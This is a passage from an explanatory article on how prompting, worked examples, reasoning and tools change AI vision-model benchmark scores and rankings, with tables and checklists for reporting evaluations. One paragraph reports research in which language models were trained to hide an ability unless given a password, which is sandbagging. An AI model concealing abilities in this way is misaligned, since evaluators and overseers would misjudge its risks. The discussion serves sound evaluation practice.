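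The prompts were also unlikely to make much difference. Yang and Chen kept values and counts out of the descriptions, so the descriptions gave the model little of the information it needed to answer. And the test wasn't precise enough to rule out a useful effect. The reported p-value for the 47 multiple-choice questions implies that removing the instructions could have moved a score of 50% to anywhere between about 39% and 62%.

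GPT-5 also reasoned before answering, as it does by default, and GPT-4o didn't, so longer reasoning may explain some of what Yang and Chen attribute to the model. They cite OpenAI's 2025 guidance as favouring short, direct instructions for reasoning models. That guidance is about wording and doesn't settle whether such models need worked examples to learn an unstated convention.

### Combining examples, reasoning and tools

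Examples and reasoning may correct the same errors, so using both may add little. Checking this requires testing each with and without the other, as Palmeiro and colleagues did for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Six examples raised its recall for outliers by 6.6 points when it answered directly and by 9.1 points when it reasoned first. Reasoning lowered recall with every prompt, by 14.5 points without examples and by 12.0 points with six. So reasoning did not replace examples for this small model, although the doubts about how the test scored plots without outliers apply here too.

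Huang and colleagues also tested models with and without reasoning, but they gave the reasoning models a different kind of example, so the effect of reasoning is hard to separate from the effect of the example type. The Prime Intellect study combined reasoning with tools but left out examples. No published study appears to test worked examples and image tools both separately and together on a perception task.

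Such an experiment could use two kinds of generated scatterplots. Some would contain clear but tiny outliers, which are hard to see, and others would contain clusters that touch, which makes it hard to decide what counts as a cluster. Each model would answer every question under all eight combinations of zero or eight examples, little or much reasoning, and a zoom tool or no tool. The tool should only crop and enlarge, because a model that can run code might find the points without using its visual perception.

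These invented figures show how to read the results at one reasoning setting.

| Plots | Neither | Examples only | Zoom only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny outliers | 40% | 44% | 75% | 79% |
| Touching clusters | 50% | 78% | 60% | 79% |

The overlap between the two methods is

score with both − score with examples − score with zoom + score with neither.

For tiny outliers, this is 79 − 44 − 75 + 40 = 0, so examples add the same four points with or without the zoom tool. For touching clusters, it is 79 − 78 − 60 + 50 = −9, because examples add 28 points alone but only 19 when the model can also zoom. The two methods therefore fix some of the same errors on touching clusters.

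Two more tests would make the results easier to explain. The first would replace the zoom tool with four enlarged quarters of every plot. If that helped as much as zooming, the gain would come from the extra detail rather than from choosing where to look. The second would include a useful crop in each example along with the answer. Some earlier systems taught a language model to call vision tools by putting sample programs in the prompt, and example crops might similarly help a small model that uses its zoom tool badly.

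The experiment would need many plots because the overlap combines four scores, while a simple gain combines two. If the scores vary about equally and independently, the overlap's margin of error is about 1.4 times as large as the gain's, so measuring it equally precisely takes twice as many plots.

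## What does a comparison between models mean when the prompt changes the score?

Without examples, GPT-4.1 nano counted clusters in scatterplots more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Flash. With six examples, it was far behind.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 57.0% | 46.6% | GPT-4.1 nano, by 10.4 points |
| One example | 51.2% | 56.2% | Flash, by 5.0 points |
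| Six examples | 56.6% | 95.7% | Flash, by 39.1 points |

Nearly all of the reversal comes from Flash, because GPT-4.1 nano's score hardly changed. Which model counts clusters better therefore depends on the prompt. Someone who uploads a chart and types a question might do better with GPT-4.1 nano, while a company that can put six labelled plots in every request would do better with Flash.

### Four quantities a score can estimate

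Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show an ability, including choosing the prompt, examples, reasoning budget, tools and number of attempts. A score can estimate at least four quantities, depending on the elicitation.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Decision it serves | GPT-4.1 nano and Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in ordinary use | Send the questions and settings that real users send | Whether to rely on a product as it comes | GPT-4.1 nano leads, if users send only a question |
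| Performance under one fixed protocol | Give every model the same text, examples and scoring | Tracking progress, or choosing a model for a system whose prompt won't change | The leader depends on the protocol |
| Best performance with a stated effort | Search over prompts, reasoning and tools up to a set budget | Whether a model could do something dangerous, or what a team could build with it | Flash leads, with 95.7% against 57.0% as the best of three prompts |
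| Ability to learn from examples | Compare scores with and without examples | Choosing a model for tasks that keep changing | Flash leads, with +49.1 points against −0.4 |

A zero-shot score does not necessarily measure how well a model performs in ordinary use. The zero-shot prompts in the scatterplot test included a format hint, which few people would type, and a business that builds a chart reader may well include examples in its prompts. To measure ordinary use, an evaluator has to find out what users send.

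A fixed protocol is the easiest of the four to reproduce. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has started a fixed-protocol programme that runs every model on the same hidden data with the same metrics. Its three initial tests combine images with text, and the largest, on pictures of genetic variants, has 10,000 trials. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

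A model's best score is always provisional, because someone may later find a better prompt. The score means little unless the evaluator also reports how much effort they put into searching for prompts.

A model's ability to learn from examples is measured as the difference between its scores with and without them, so a large gain can reflect a low score without examples. In counting clusters, GPT-4o gained 45.6 points and GPT-4.1 only 30.0, but GPT-4.1 was more accurate with every prompt. The gain also varies by task, as it did for GPT-4.1 nano between clusters and outliers.

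### How stable are rankings?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measures the stability of a ranking with Spearman's rank correlation. If n models each move by d places between two prompts, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The formula gives these values for the ten models that Palmeiro and colleagues tested.

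| Task | None and one example | One and six examples | None and six examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting clusters | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Counting outliers | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

For outliers, the rankings with one and six examples are mostly similar, but neither resembles the zero-shot ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning came first without examples and fifth with six, while GPT-4o rose from seventh to second. The zero-shot scores may mostly reflect how readily each model answers "0", which is the correct answer for more than half of the plots.

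For clusters, 12 of the 45 pairs of models changed order between the prompt with no examples and the prompt with six, and GPT-4.1 nano was in five of those pairs. Only two of the 12 pairs, GPT-4.1 nano with Flash and GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-4o, were more than ten points apart with both prompts. In most of the others, the two models had similar scores with at least one of the prompts.

Much smaller changes to a prompt can also reorder models. In *Brittlebench* (2026), which tested changes such as typos and extra spaces, a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Rankings were generally steadier with few-shot prompts, though even the mildest changes altered them in about half of the tasks. This is a strict measure, because one swap between two nearly tied models counts as a changed ranking.

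When a language model scores the answers, the grader's prompt can also affect the comparison. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 prompts for a grader that judged how harmful six models' responses were. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, and the reversals occurred among closely matched models in the middle. On average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order between two grading prompts.

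*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found less stable rankings on some tasks. Across five wordings of a grading prompt, GPT-4o ranged from first to third of four models on one task, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last. Counting tests avoid this problem because a script can grade them by comparing the model's count with the true number.

Large gaps between models therefore usually remain when the prompt is reworded, but adding examples can eliminate them, as when GPT-4.1 nano lost its lead over Flash.

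### The same prompt for all, or the best prompt for each?

Giving every model the same prompt holds constant one possible cause of a difference in scores. It also takes little effort, lets other researchers repeat the comparison, and prevents the evaluator from putting more work into a favourite model's prompt. It is the right comparison for a buyer whose software already has a fixed prompt.

The weakness of this approach is that no prompt is neutral. Whoever wrote the prompt probably tried it on a particular model, and its conventions may suit some models better than others. For example, the scatterplot test asked for x before y, so it partly tested how well Gemini models could depart from their usual order.

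Test conditions can also differ between models that receive the same text. In the scatterplot test, OpenAI's models received images at the "high" detail setting and Google's at a "medium" resolution setting. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was 1 for o3 and o4-mini and 0 for the rest. Developers offer different settings, so an evaluator often can't match them exactly.

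Choosing the best prompt for each model avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable instruction, and resembles what a competent team would do before using the model. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared six models on seven benchmarks and found that using the best-performing prompt raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the rankings on five of the benchmarks. Qwen3 4B came last on all seven with the baseline prompt, but its average place improved to 5.14 out of six with the best-performing prompts.

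Comparing models on their best prompts has no natural stopping point, because an evaluator can always try another prompt. Suppose model A scores 60% with the first prompt and 70% after 20 attempts, while model B scores 50% and then 75%. Which model wins depends on when the evaluator stops. A comparison with tuned prompts also partly measures the evaluator's skill, and it is harder for others to repeat.

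*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies with members from the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Singapore, among others. It recommends always scoring models' outputs in the same way, but letting the purpose of the test decide how far to standardise the prompts. It notes that a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

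Most comparisons of ability are fairest when every model gets the same search for a prompt, rather than the same prompt. The evaluator tries the same candidate prompts and sets of examples on every model, with the same number of attempts, and uses separate data to pick each model's best combination. Publishing every model's score with every candidate would let readers compare the models both on the same prompt and on each model's best one.

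### Choosing a prompt by its test score

Choosing either the prompt or the number of examples by test score inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of ten prompts and the test has 115 independent questions. Each score then has a standard error of 4.7 points. If the ten scores are independent, the highest is typically about 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the evaluator would report about 57%.

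The ten prompts are tested on the same questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the inflation. If the correlation between the scores were 0.5, the typical reported result would be about 55%, and five points of that would still be due to luck rather than ability. Running the chosen prompt once on new questions removes this bias.

The same bias favors whichever model is tested with more prompts. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 50%. If the evaluator tries 20 independent prompts on one and keeps the best score, but tries only one prompt on the other, the first will appear nearly nine points better on average. The gap may be larger in practice because some prompts really are better than others.

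*One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested how much the choice of prompt can distort a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. When one model had its best prompt and the others kept their default prompts, the rankings changed meaningfully. A developer who tunes prompts for a new model and copies the other models' scores from a default run will produce the same distortion, even without intending to.

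Counting the prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. An evaluator who has worked with one company's models for years may write ten good prompts for those models and ten mediocre ones for another company's. An automated search with the same budget for each model reduces this advantage, although the search method may also suit some models better than others.

### How large is the sample really?

Because the 1,725 scatterplots show only 115 sets of points, they provide less information than 1,725 unrelated plots would.

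The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent questions is √(p × (1 − p) / n). At 50% accuracy, it is √(0.25 / 1,725), or 1.2 percentage points, if all 1,725 plots are independent, and √(0.25 / 115), or 4.7 points, if only the 115 data samples are independent.

The truth lies between these extremes and depends on r, the correlation between results for the same points in different designs. With 15 designs, the effective number of plots is

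1,725 / (1 + 14 × r).

| Correlation r | Effective number of plots | Standard error at 50% | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,725 | 1.2 points | ±2.4 points |
| 0.5 | 216 | 3.4 points | ±6.7 points |
| 1 | 115 | 4.7 points | ±9.1 points |

If the responses are saved, the evaluator doesn't have to guess r. They average each data sample's 15 results, take the standard deviation of the 115 averages, and divide it by √115. To compare two models, they do the same with the differences between the models' results on each sample.

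If all the plots were independent, GPT-4.1 nano's zero-shot lead of 10.4 points would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so it would clearly be real. If only the 115 data samples are independent, the margin is about 13 points, and the lead could be chance. Under the same cautious assumption, Flash's 39-point lead with six examples far exceeds its margin of about 10 points, and the total shift of 49.5 points far exceeds its margin of about 16. Adding examples therefore did change the comparison, but it is uncertain whether GPT-4.1 nano is really better without them.

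These margins treat the two models' results as unrelated, although both models saw the same plots. A paired comparison would usually be more precise.

With six examples, the five best models score so close together that their order could easily change with new data. They range from 94.3% for o4-mini to 97.2% for o3, and the margin of error on that 2.9-point difference is about 5 points if only the data samples are independent.

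Whether GPT-4.1 nano "won" without examples also depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on one fixed set of questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. GPT-4.1 nano answered more of these 1,725 questions correctly, but that doesn't establish that it would do so on new scatterplots.

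Using a different set of points for every plot would have made the test more informative for the same number of requests. The standard error at 50% accuracy would have been 1.2 points, about a quarter of the most cautious estimate. Reusing the same points across designs is still the right choice for learning how design affects accuracy, because it keeps the data constant.

Testing on more plots can't remove the error that comes from using a single set of examples. If scatterplot scores varied between example sets as much as Qwen3-VL 32B's leg counts did in the Princeton test, a few-shot score from one set would have an extra standard error of 14.6 points.

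### When a low score gives false assurance

Safety evaluators want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, and a weak prompt can hide the ability. Suppose a company adds extra safeguards to a model only if its accuracy on a dangerous task exceeds 50%. If GPT-4o scored the same on that task as it did on cluster counting, it would get no extra safeguards when tested without examples (44.6%), even though anyone who can label six images could raise its accuracy to 90.2%.

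A low score shows only that one way of prompting the model didn't work, while a high score on new questions is good evidence that the model has the ability being tested, provided that the answers didn't leak and the model didn't cheat.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. AISI also points out that malicious users differ in skill, knowledge and computing resources. A single "best" score therefore isn't enough for a risk assessment. An evaluator could report the scores a novice would get with a plain question, a careful user with a few examples, and an expert team with tools and weeks of work.

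In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to draw it out without the password. Few-shot prompting was among the methods they tried, but fine-tuning worked best. A model can thus have an ability and still do badly with ordinary prompts. But these models were trained to hide the ability, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models.

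A heavily tuned score can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating how well a model works in ordinary use. A blind person who relies on a model to describe charts will probably send an image and a short question, with no solved examples. If the product's advertised accuracy comes from six matched examples or a team of engineers with custom tools, that person will get worse results than advertised. Overestimating the model's ability could also lead a developer to impose unnecessary restrictions.

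People making a safety decision need to know the best performance a model reaches with a stated amount of prompting effort, while people deciding whether to rely on a product need to know how it performs in ordinary use. Publishing both results takes little more work than publishing one, because a sensible search for the best prompt starts from the ordinary prompt.

### What the elicitation guidelines recommend

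METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published guidelines to help evaluators decide which failures to fix (METR, 2024). It distinguishes "spurious" failures, "real" failures, and "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on some tasks may hurt on others. The guidelines are mainly for autonomous agents, but most of the categories also apply to failures on scatterplot tasks.

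| Failure | METR's category | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes "three clusters" and the script expects {3} | Spurious: simple formatting | Fixes it or counts the answer as correct, even in the final test |
| The model treats touching clusters as one, and the question never defined a cluster | Spurious: ambiguous instructions | Fixes it, even in the final test |
| The model sees the plot clearly but miscounts five clusters as four | Real | Tries to fix it on development tasks, then leaves any failures in the final test |
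| The model checks every point so carefully that it runs out of tokens on crowded plots | Tradeoff | Fixes it everywhere, or tunes on development tasks and accepts the remaining failures |

On this view, examples that explain an undefined term fix a fault in the test, so the few-shot score is the better measure of counting. But evaluators must judge which failures are spurious, and METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that the method may overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious. METR also calls its recommendations informed guesses, because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed the categories experimentally.

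METR suggests several ways to check an elicitation result. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks may mean that the elicitation was overfitted. Evaluators can also run the same procedure on a well-known model to see whether its score looks reasonable. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the evaluated model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one.

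The International Network recommends dividing the questions into an exploratory set of about two to five items for manual experiments, a tuning set with 70% to 80% of the items, and an evaluation set with the remaining 20% to 30%. The evaluator uses the evaluation set only for the final result. The Network calls tuning on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

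This division would split the scatterplot test into roughly three data samples for exploration, 84 for tuning and 28 for evaluation, with all 15 designs of each sample kept together. At 50% accuracy, the cautious standard error would be 9.4 points, too large for most comparisons. But the Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a program can easily generate new scatterplots. It would be better to keep all 115 samples for tuning and generate about 1,070 new ones for the final test, which would give a margin of error of 3 points either way.

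Anthropic's safety testing also distinguishes between ability and ordinary use. Its *System Card* (2026) covers two configurations of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block some requests, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure underlying capability or Fable to measure what general users experience, and states which one it used.

### How developers report image scores

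Developers often report headline scores on image tests for a model at its strongest settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports its headline scores on Chartography, the test of professional charts, for models without tools and at their highest available effort unless otherwise noted.

| Model | Chartography, no tools |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% |
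| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8% |

Stating the tools and effort behind a score is good practice. Without that information, the older Claude Fable 5, which reportedly reached 73% with a zoom tool, would look as good at reading charts as Fable 5.2.

The page doesn't mention worked examples or give margins of error for these scores, and it refers readers to the system card for the methods. The top two models are 0.9 points apart. If their answers were independent, it would take about 19,000 questions to show that a gap this small wasn't due to chance. It would take far fewer to show the same for the 28.6-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1.

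Scores for other companies' models may also come from a different set-up. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it generally takes these scores from the other developers' published results or from public leaderboards, though it sometimes runs the tests itself. Each developer has good reason to find the settings that suit its own model. Such a table may therefore compare each model at its best, but with unequal and unknown amounts of effort spent finding those settings.

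Reporting a model's scores both with and without tools is more informative than reporting only one. A digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, *Section 6*, gives both scores for CharXiv, a test of reasoning about charts.

| Model | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.9% |
| Difference | 24.6 points | 14.3 points |

Tools shrank the gap by ten points, although they removed a slightly larger share of Mythos Preview's errors (51%) than of Opus 4.6's (45%). Each score is an average over five trials at maximum effort. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't make the set of charts more representative.

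Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists a strict pass rate of 29.8% for Claude Fable 5 on the document test GDP.pdf, and scores of 72.7% and 87.6% with an internal harness (the software that surrounds a model and manages its work) and Python tools. These figures appear to use different metrics, and a comparison needs the same scoring rule throughout, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the tools.

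Independent tests can be too small to settle a claim about which model is best. Anthropic called Fable 5 the new state of the art for vision. *Claude Fable 5 for Vision*, by Roboflow, a company that sells computer vision software, disputes this because the model came tenth on Roboflow's own set of image tasks. It solved 50 of 67 (74.6%), even at maximum effort. That score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and two models would have to differ by about 15 points for the gap to be clearly more than chance. Tenth place is therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, and a lead of one or two points would also have been weak evidence for it.

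### A reporting checklist

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation before running it and reporting it afterwards. Writing the plan first makes it harder to choose a prompt, metric or set of examples based on the results. The checklist below covers few-shot tests on images, and the last column applies it to the scatterplot test.

| What to report | Scatterplot test |
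|---|---|
| The quantity the score estimates and the decision it should inform | Performance under three fixed protocols, to help people choose models and prompts |
| The full text of every prompt | Given for all five tasks |
| The number of examples, how they were chosen and their order | Zero, one or six, drawn at random by type of data; order not stated |
| The number of example sets and the variation between them | One set, so the variation is unknown |
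| Overlap between examples, tuning data and test data | Not stated, though the sample counts suggest that the examples were left out of the test |
| The exact model version, image settings and temperature | Given for every model |
| The reasoning budget and the tools | Reasoning settings given; no tools described |
| The number of attempts per question and how they were combined | One request per plot, task and prompt |
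| The prompts and settings tried for each model, including those discarded | Three prompting strategies for every model; no earlier trials described |
| The scoring rule, including unusable responses and empty lists | Thresholds given; treatment of unusable responses and empty lists not stated |
| The number of independent images as well as the total | Both given: 115 data samples and 1,725 plots |
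| Margins of error that allow for repeated images | Not given for the models' scores |
| The response to every question | Summary scores only in the paper |

Most of these details belong in an appendix, but a caption can include the essential ones: "Gemini 2.5 Flash counted clusters correctly in 95.7% of 1,725 plots (115 data samples, each plotted in 15 designs), with one set of six random examples, no reasoning, no tools and one attempt per plot."
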